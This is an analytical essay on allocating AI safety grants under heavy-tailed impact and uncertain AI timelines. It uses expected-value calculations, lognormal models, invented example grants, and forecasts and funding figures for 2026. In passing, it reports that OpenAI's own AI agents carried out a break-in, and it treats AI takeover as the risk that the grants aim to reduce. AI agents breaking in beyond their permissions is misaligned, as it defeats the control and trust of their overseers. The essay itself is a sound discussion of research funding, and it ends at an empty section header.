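# Allocating AI safety funding when impact is heavy-tailed and depends on how far AI advances

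## Expected value, heavy tails and the money available for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they pursue goals their developers never intended. AI companies and governments fund part of this work. Philanthropists fund much of the work outside the companies, including academic research, training programmes, policy work and independent testing. They have to choose among proposals that range from a stipend for one student to tens of millions of dollars for an institute, usually with little evidence of what any of them will achieve.

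Choosing AI safety grants is harder than choosing grants in most charity, for two reasons. A few grants may do most of the good, so a funder's overall impact can depend on whether it finds them. The value of a grant also depends on how far and how fast AI advances after the money is paid out, and experts disagree about that. Probability theory and economics provide the tools for dealing with both problems.

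### Expected value

The expected value of a grant is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method from the grantmaker that has long been the largest in AI safety, illustrates the idea with two grants of $1 million each. The first would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is

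0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented.

The two sums match, and Coefficient Giving regards the grants as equally promising.

A funder who makes the risky grant once has a 90% chance of preventing no deaths. With ten such grants whose results are independent, that chance is 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). The outcome is likely to be near the expected value only if the funder makes many grants. With a hundred, the chance of preventing no deaths drops to about one in 38,000, and the most likely number of successes is ten.

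Expected value does not reflect this spread, so Coefficient Giving says it has no inherent preference for low or high risk. But it suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and failed grants can have real downsides, so great uncertainty can still be a reason to pick the safer grant.

The example is also easier than the real problem, because epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths a vaccine prevented. An AI safety grant mostly changes the probability of a catastrophe by a small amount, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody can be sure that the grant helped prevent it. The probabilities in the expected value calculation are matters of judgement, as are many of the values assigned to outcomes.

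### Heavy tails

Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large values make up much of the total and the mean lies far above the median (the value in the middle, with half the cases below it). Among a hundred adults chosen at random, the richest may well own a large part of the group's wealth, while the tallest will account for little more than 1% of its combined height. Coefficient Giving expects the good done by its grants to be distributed more like wealth than height, with "a few successes" accounting for a disproportionate share. It is willing to fund many failures for the sake of those few successes, an approach it calls hits-based giving.

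The standard model of a heavy-tailed distribution is the lognormal, in which the natural logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. For example, the good a research grant does might be proportional to the product of the problem's importance, the team's skill, the idea's soundness and the number of developers who adopt the result. If each factor varies severalfold from grant to grant, the product can vary by a factor of hundreds.

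Suppose the natural log of impact has a standard deviation of 2, and set the impact of the median grant at 1.

- A grant one standard deviation above the median has an impact of e², or about 7.4. One standard deviation below gives 1/7.4, or about 0.14. Roughly two thirds of grants fall between these values.
- The mean of a lognormal is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the log. With σ = 2 this is again e², so the mean is about 7.4 times the median. The good grants pull it up far more than the bad ones can pull it down, since a grant in the lower half can fall short of the median by 1 at most. About 84% of grants do less good than the mean.
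- The top 1% begins 2.326 standard deviations above the median, at an impact of about 105. To find this group's share of the total, weight each grant by its impact. The weighting moves the whole bell curve up by σ standard deviations, here 2, so the cutoff now stands only 0.326 standard deviations above the centre. About 37% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, and so the top 1% of grants hold about 37% of the total impact.

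By the same method, the bottom half of the grants together contribute about 2.3% of the total. All of these figures are sensitive to σ, and the same formulas give them for other values.

| Standard deviation of log impact | Mean ÷ median | Share of impact from top 1% | Share from bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 90 | 75% | 0.1% |

A funder can therefore learn little about the mean from a modest number of grants. With fifty grants from the σ = 2 distribution, the chance of having none from the top 1% is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Most funders of that size would underestimate the average impact of such grants from their own record, and a lucky minority would badly overestimate it.

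A power law has a heavier tail than the lognormal. Each time the threshold is multiplied by ten, the number of grants above it falls by the same factor under a power law, but by a larger factor each time under the lognormal. In a lognormal with σ = 2, about one grant in 8 exceeds ten times the median, one in 94 exceeds a hundred times and one in 3,600 exceeds a thousand times, so the number falls by a factor of 12 and then by a factor of 39. The lognormal tail eventually thins fast enough to keep the mean finite.

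A power law can have an infinite mean. If grants at least ten times as good are always exactly ten times as rare, grants with impact between 10 and 100 contribute as much to the mean as those between 1 and 10, and so does every further tenfold band, so the sum has no limit. If the better grants are even slightly rarer than that, the mean is finite. Any real set of grants has done a finite amount of good, but when the mean is infinite, the average of past results never converges, because a new largest success can outweigh everything before it. Expected value also can't be used to choose between two grants if it is infinite for both. A few dozen past grants are rarely enough to tell whether a lognormal or a power law fits better, because the two differ most in the far tail, where there are almost no data.

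### Average and marginal return

Even an exact mean would only give the average return on past dollars. A funder deciding whether to give more needs the marginal return, which is the good that the next dollar does. The two usually differ because organisations tend to do their best projects and make their best hires first.

Suppose one institute has produced 1,000 units of good with $10 million, and another has produced 500 with the same amount. The first has already hired everyone it wanted, so another $1 million would add only 20 units. The second has a strong team waiting and would add 40. The next million should go to the second institute, even though the first has twice the average return.

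In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that each additional dollar should do roughly the same amount of good in any of the organisation's funds, because if one area offers a higher return, money should move there until the advantage disappears. A funder's funding bar is the lowest marginal return at which it will still make a grant. Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers cite the bar as one reason why groups they rate highly still have gaps in their budgets. Such a group could do some good with more money, but less than the same money would do elsewhere.

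Berger also sees a limit to this way of thinking. He describes many of Coefficient Giving's best grants as "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they cleared the bar by a wide margin. The hard part was getting something to fund, since staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate an organisation. This is roughly what one would expect when impact is heavy-tailed. Most of the total impact comes from grants far above the bar, where fine comparisons of the next dollar hardly matter, and a funder who attends only to the margin may put too little effort into finding such grants.

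### Two meanings of scale

People in this field use "scale" in two senses. Funders scale a grant by adding money, while developers scale AI systems by using more computing power and data, which makes the systems more capable. A claim about "impact at scale" can therefore be true of larger grants but false of more capable AI, or the reverse.

Grant sizes vary widely. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to the student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant, 144 times as large. The smaller grant was still a considerable success. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and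 by early 2026, according to Berger's letter, it took around 100 scholars in each of several cohorts a year.

AI progress lies outside a funder's control, and funders have been poor at predicting it. Berger writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but it did not. He now sees continued fast progress as the default, though he notes that such extrapolation can also drive bubbles. The important question for a funder is whether and when AI systems will reach transformative capability, which roughly means the power to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Research on supervising AI systems that do the work of whole laboratories is very valuable if such systems arrive soon, but much of it may go unused for decades if progress stalls.

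The two kinds of scale also affect each other. According to Coefficient Giving, by early 2025 more capable models had made experimental safety research easier, and the main shortage had shifted from useful research directions to funding and talent. Its technical AI safety team responded by raising its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was split among more than 200 grants, so the average was below $800,000.

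### Who funds AI safety, and with how much

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It was formed by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Their foundation, Good Ventures, remains its largest source of money. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI. In 2025 it directed a total of over $1 billion across all causes. In the spring it forecast about $1 billion in AI grants for 2026 from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors it advises. In March Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year, because his staff might spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb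 larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

Smaller funds support some of the work that Coefficient Giving does not. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes many of its grants to individuals and small projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recruits temporary evaluators who study applicants for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars. These funds may be the only alternative for a researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down or has not had time to consider.

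Far larger sums are now tied to the AI companies themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI equity, making it the largest charity in the United States. It had started that year with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million during it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Those commitments equal about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025.

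Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may release a comparable amount. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the charitable pledges around the listing into three channels.

| Channel | Value | Share price assumed | Terms and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion | $87.64 | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for distributing money |
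| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion | $95 | Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one pledged; many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Seven co-founders, 80% of their equity | $112 billion | $83 | Not legally binding; a lockup of up to a year applies |

At the listing price the three channels together come to roughly $250 billion, a total that moves with the share price.

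Most of this money is not earmarked for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has three programmes, covering life sciences, "AI resilience" and civil society. Only the AI resilience programme is close to AI safety, and it covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Outside that programme, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism.

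Anthropic has said more explicitly that its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the new fund exists to make other kinds of giving possible (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The only use it has suggested for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Its other recent commitments also fund things other than safety research. Canelakes lists $200 million for the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The closest to safety funding on her list is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending from outside the fund.

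The co-founders have not decided who will receive their money. The employees' giving is harder to predict. Some have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and counts AI safety among its main causes. But Pollard found that charities working on global poverty and wild animal welfare are preparing for the same windfall. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving say that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, partly as investments, though such hopes are weaker evidence of future funding than budgets would be.

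Two estimates of yearly giving from AI wealth to all causes are similar. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, a figure Pollard describes as napkin math. Stan reports that Berger expects roughly $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 1% of Ransohoff's figure went to technical AI safety, that would be $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2025. But people to choose the grants are scarce. Coefficient Giving already expects each new AI grantmaker it hires to direct more than $30 million in the first year.

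## Estimating a grant's value if AI keeps advancing and if it stalls

A grantmaker can't wait to see how far AI will advance before paying for work whose value depends on it. The usual method is to divide the future into scenarios, value the grant in each, and add up the results:

value of a grant = the sum, over all scenarios, of (probability of the scenario) × (reduction in risk in it) × (value of the future saved in it).

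Three scenarios are enough to illustrate how to estimate a grant's value. In the fast scenario, AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the slower scenario, they do so between 2029 and 2040. In the stall scenario, they don't do so before 2041.

A single grant changes the probability of an AI catastrophe so little that basis points of risk are a more convenient unit than percentages. One basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so a grant that lowered the probability from 10% to 9.99% would remove one basis point of risk.

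### Three invented grants

Consider three hypothetical grants. Grant A pays one researcher $200,000 to develop an untested idea. Grant B gives $5 million to an independent group that tests AI models. Grant C gives $100 million to a new research institute.

| Grant | Cost | Basis points removed if fast | If slower | If stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, untested idea | $200,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
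| B, model-testing group | $5 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| C, institute | $100 million | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The untested idea needs years to develop, so it does little good in the fast scenario. The testing group can start on current models immediately, but its tests go out of date. The institute spends its first years hiring and does best when it has a decade to work.

Suppose for now that the future is worth the same in every scenario, so that the last term in the formula drops out. Give the fast, slower and stall scenarios probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Grant B then removes

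0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.3625 basis points,

or 0.0725 for each $1 million. Grant A removes only 0.0145 basis points in total, but it costs a twenty-fifth as much, and its return per $1 million is also 0.0725. Other probabilities break the tie.

| Probability of fast, slower, stall | A, per $1 million | B, per $1 million | C, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.0495 | 0.0855 | 0.047 |
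| 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.0725 | 0.0725 | 0.053 |
| 0.3, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.0955 | 0.0595 | 0.059 |

Per $1 million, B removes 0.09 basis points more than A in the fast scenario and 0.09 fewer in each of the other two, a slower path and a stall. B is therefore the better use of money whenever the fast scenario is more likely than not, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between the other two.

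Grant C never comes first per dollar, whatever the probabilities of the three scenarios. A funder who put half its money into grants like A and half into grants like B would remove more risk in every scenario than by spending the same amount on C. But spending $100 million this way would require 250 researchers as promising as A and ten testing groups as good as B, and there may not be that many. C's figures are also averages over the whole $100 million, and its first few million would probably do more good than its last few million.

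### Work for an early deadline and work for a late one

The risk reductions in the first table were made up, but a real funder has to estimate them. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models what those estimates should depend on. It compares an extra unit of safety work aimed at roughly human-level AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years and so by 2035, with one aimed at AI that arrives later (L), in 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt leaves out futures in which AI takes even longer because he thinks current work matters less in them.

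The model starts from ignorance about how hard the safety problem is. Suppose that solving it might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold band in that range is equally likely to hold the true figure. There are four bands, so each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. A doubling adds about 7.5 points, whether it takes the total from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. In symbols, the chance of success with total effort x is

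P(x) = a + k ln x,

where a and k are constants. The marginal return is the slope of this curve, k/x. A researcher-year added to 100 others is worth a hundred times as much as one added to 10,000.

The relevant total is everything that people will have devoted to the problem by the deadline, including work that nobody has yet done. Cotton-Barratt writes this as r(S) for the early problem and r(L) for the later one. He also allows for nearsightedness. People working today have a poorer idea of what will help against a distant problem than against a near one, so he multiplies by a relevance factor, n. With p for the probability of facing each problem at all, the value of an extra unit of work is

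v(S) = p(S) × k × n(S) / r(S), and v(L) = p(L) × k × n(L) / r(L).

Dividing the first by the second cancels k and leaves

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The constant k may differ slightly between the two problems. It depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, but even if that were six for one problem and three for the other, the answer would change only by a factor of two.

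Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford. Their median for the ratio of probabilities was 0.22, so they thought AI by 2035 much less likely than AI in the following fifty years. For relevance the median was 1.5 in favour of early work. For total effort it was 10, because the later problem would have decades more in which to attract people and money. The product is

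0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though the early problem was less than a quarter as likely to arise.

This version takes no account of work that creates more work. A good paper may bring new researchers into the field, and they may bring in others. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme, with effort on each problem growing exponentially from whatever base it has. If a grant raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total is still 1% higher when the deadline comes, however late that is. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase always adds the same amount to the chance of success. The date then stops mattering, and so does future effort. What counts is the work already done, h, because one more unit is a larger percentage of a small base. The ratio becomes

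v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

where 3 is the median estimate of how much more past work had gone into the later problem. Now later-focused work is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models. He concludes from the second that work for late scenarios is useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, so it should aim to do that. The training programme MATS fits this description better than a technical result about today's AI models. An institute like grant C would do some of both kinds of work.

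Individual estimates varied widely around the medians, from 1.4 to 30 for total effort and from 0.5 to 3 for relevance. Multiplying all the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt himself warns. If it rose with the square root instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the first model would come out almost exactly even. The model also no longer applies if the problem's difficulty is better known. For example, if every workable solution needed at least 5,000 researcher-years and the early deadline allowed only 1,000, extra work on the early problem would achieve nothing, even though the problem would look highly neglected.

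Neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

### How the forecasts have moved

The most dated number in the model is the 0.22 ratio of probabilities. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt could write that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon, but forecasters now argue about whether it will come by 2027. With his other medians unchanged, even the growth model favours early work once the ratio passes one third, meaning a 25% chance that AI arrives by 2035 if it arrives within 70 years.

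The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's forecasts shifted during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

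In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, with a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

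That earlier forecast is equivalent to a probability close to 0.5 for the fast scenario, where grants A and B tie. In August, a funder using Kokotajlo's forecast would have been indifferent between the two grants, while one using his colleagues' forecasts would have preferred A. By November, a funder using any of their forecasts would have preferred B.

The biggest influence on the new forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it after seeing internal evidence at the company. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the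 most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress linearly gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Using staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. These estimates are fairly close, but several rely on the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Outsiders also can't check much of that report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

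A second piece of evidence appeared two weeks later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss (strictly, the logarithm of a measure called perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

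This shows that something changed at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the new rate will last. The forum commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break in the trend coincides with a model that one of its leaders described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that explains the break, part of the steep section is OpenAI catching up. Loss is also only a partial measure, because it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

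*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the November forecast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, since a company whose researchers become more productive would want to. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, a standard model of AI progress gives a 1.24-fold speed-up with no extra help from AI. He also doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic researchers reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. In the same model, even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about this trade-off more carefully, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount rather than lose the AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of about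 1.3 times and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12 times.

He also objects that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because other fields may lack the data to learn from. This wouldn't change the probability of the fast scenario, which requires only that AI research be automated. But it would make that scenario less sudden and change another term in the formula, the amount of risk each grant can remove in that scenario.

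In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with AI companies' internal measurements of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability in real research work. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times those Google measured. This is a good reason to keep substantial weight on the slower scenario.

However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly all of them were too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. A funder who discounted forecasts of rapid progress, assuming that people always exaggerate about AI, would have been wrong throughout this period.

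Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, falls between the camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This implies that the fast scenario's probability is well above one half. Like the AI Futures forecast, however, his estimate assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Both Mowshowitz and the AI Futures group want more time before anyone builds such a system, and if companies or governments agreed on a pause, some of the probability would move to the slower scenario, or to the stall if the pause held past 2040. A funder needs a probability that allows for a pause. With that allowance, 0.5 for the fast scenario is easy to defend, and neither 0.3 nor 0.7 is unreasonable. Unfortunately, A is clearly better at some probabilities in this range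 and B at others.

### What the future is worth in each scenario

The calculation so far assumes that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it happens. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, drops this assumption in a rough note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). The note compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It ignores how likely each world is and considers only leverage, the impact that a given resource would have if that world came about. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if takeover is avoided.

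A future without AI takeover can still go badly. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on avoiding takeover and on meeting the conditions in the rows above it.

| Probability | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
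| People with good enough values have influence | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reason well and can bargain with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (best achievable = 1) | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the other four. (Mia's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, which doesn't change the order.) Will values these futures far less than Mia does, mostly because he has a stricter idea of good enough values, but the choice between dates depends only on the ratios within each column. A future saved in the 2035 world is worth 29% more than one saved in the 2027 world on Mia's estimates, and 54% more on Will's.

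Mia's reasoning about power shows why the middle date wins. She defines extreme concentration as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every rival and China 10%. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% under an American lead, and the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% under a Chinese one. The total is

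0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.24,

which leaves the 76% in the table. By 2035 a slower and better prepared transition cuts the American coup risk to 10%. By 2045 it is 7%, but China's chance of the decisive lead has risen to 50%, and this cancels the gain.

The choice of which world to focus on depends on both these ratios and how much risk a person could reduce in each world. They should concentrate on the 2027 world if they could remove at least 30–50% more risk there than in the 2035 world. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, because few other talented people are ready to help in the 2027 world.

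Forethought advises funders, by contrast, to concentrate on scenarios close to 2035. In the early scenario, people are in short supply, and it is hard to see how anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028. A later deadline leaves time to build organisations, train staff and grow resources. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. A slower transition might even allow funders to hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers under human control. For work that aims to improve the future other than by preventing takeover, such as protecting democratic institutions, Forethought tentatively suggests later dates still, because that work is useful only if humanity survives, and survival looks more likely when there is more time.

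The advice to funders is mainly about large sums. It applies better to the charitable pledges around Anthropic's listing than to a $5 million grant for a testing group that already has a team and access to models. Someone making that grant doesn't have to find uses for billions of dollars, and is in much the same position as a researcher who can start tomorrow.

It also leaves out probability, and the forecasts have shortened since January. If the fast scenario has a probability of 0.5 and the slower one 0.35, the fast scenario is 1.43 times as likely. That roughly offsets the greater value of a future saved around 2035, which is 1.29 times as high by Mia's estimate and 1.54 times by Will's.

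Suppose the 2027, 2035 and 2045 worlds represent the fast, slower and stall scenarios, and the probability not assigned to the fast scenario is split 70:30 between slower and stall, as in the middle case. When every future was worth the same, B overtook A once the fast scenario's probability reached 50%. With Mia's values, that threshold rises to about 52%, and with Will's, to about 58%. These shifts are small compared with the disagreement over the probability, so a funder would do better to spend its time on the forecast than on refining these values.

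The authors would probably agree that their figures shouldn't be relied on heavily, since they describe several of them as illegible guesses. They began by expecting the longest timelines to have the most valuable futures, but changed their minds while filling in the table. They say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, the short timelines could easily have come first. They most want readers to take away the concept that the value of averting a takeover depends on what would follow it, and the note is persuasive on that point regardless of the figures.

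### Planning for convenient worlds

All of these methods estimate what a grant would do if a particular scenario came true. A funder using them risks assuming a scenario in which its grants matter, and then planning as though that scenario were real. Organisations have a reason to focus on the scenario that suits their work, such as the fast scenario for one whose staff are good at testing models, or the 2035 scenario for one that trains undergraduates.

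Multiplying each benefit by the probability of its scenario, as the formula does, prevents this mistake. If a funder skips that step and compares grants A and B in their best scenarios, A looks better, at 0.15 basis points per $1 million in the slower scenario against B's 0.10 in the fast one. But with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 for the scenarios, B is worth 0.0855 basis points per $1 million and A only 0.0495.

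The mistake is harder to spot when a plan depends on several conditions. Suppose a grant to draft emergency AI legislation would remove 10 basis points of risk if the fast scenario came about (probability 0.5), an accident then alarmed legislators (0.3), and they turned to this particular group for a draft (0.1). Its expected contribution is 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15 basis points. Counting only the first condition would give 5 basis points. The grant may still be worth funding at the right price, but the estimate of risk reduction has to include the other two conditions, and applicants have an incentive to leave them out.

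It is less clear which way funders lean in practice. Cotton-Barratt saw reasons they might lean either way. People like problems that are close and concrete, which would draw them towards early scenarios, but they also hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon and doesn't come, most people will later feel that the chance was obviously zero, and few want to spend twenty years on work that will look silly in hindsight. On balance he suspected that the fear of looking silly was stronger and that early scenarios got too little work. That fear should be weaker now that the odds of a fast scenario are near one half. After the November forecasts, the more likely error may be too much work on early scenarios. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

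He suggests that a good plan must not need more time than 2027 allows, but must also have a fallback if events take longer. This test would be too strict for each grant, since a funder can support two grants that each cover the scenario in which the other fails. It makes more sense for the budget as a whole.

It can still improve individual grants. Forethought notes that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI takes longer than expected. The testers in grant B could do the same, and a funder could ask them from the start to publish their methods and design some tests that will carry over to later models. If that raised B's effect in the slower scenario from 0.3 to 0.4 basis points at no extra cost, its return at the middle probabilities would rise from 0.0725 to 0.0795 per $1 million, putting it ahead of A under the same forecast.

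## Judging how unequal grant outcomes are and what that favours

Each risk reduction in the table for grants A, B and C is an average over many possible outcomes. Grant A's 0.0145 basis points could be a near-certain reduction of about that size or a 1% chance of a 1.45 basis point reduction. A funder looking for long shots like the second would search more widely, ask applicants different questions and accept many more failures. Whether that makes sense depends on how unequal outcomes are, and nearly all the data on that come from outside AI safety.

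### Health, education and climate programmes

Global health has the best data because researchers can measure very different programmes in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is roughly a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compares 108 health interventions in poor countries. For each $1,000, the worst averts 0.02 DALYs, the median 5 and the best 300. The best therefore does 60 times as much good as the median and 15,000 times as much as the worst. If a donor funded all of them equally, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

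A lognormal distribution gives the same 80% if the natural log of impact has a standard deviation of about 1.7, slightly below the 2 in the earlier example. The top 1% would then account for about 26% of total impact.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours looked for the same pattern in other fields. The table gives some of the results from its *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023).

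| Programmes compared | Average of top 2.5% ÷ median | Average of top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health, poor countries (Ord's data) | 52 | 11 |
| Public health, UK | 120 | 15 |
| US social policies with a net benefit | 68 | 16 |
| Education, poor countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |
| Education, UK | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The British education figures are the exception. They cover few programmes, and most come from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and so contain less random error. This suggests that some of the spread in the other rows is random error.

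Outcomes also vary less within a narrower field. Among the American policies that deal only with criminal justice, the top 2.5% do about three times as much good as the mean, compared with 16 times for all the beneficial policies. AI safety is also a single field, though it includes activities as different as mathematics and lobbying.

About 70 of the roughly 370 American policies left people worse off. The harm was heavy-tailed too. The worst 2.5% of the harmful policies did 172 times as much damage as the median harmful one.

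### Start-ups and scientists

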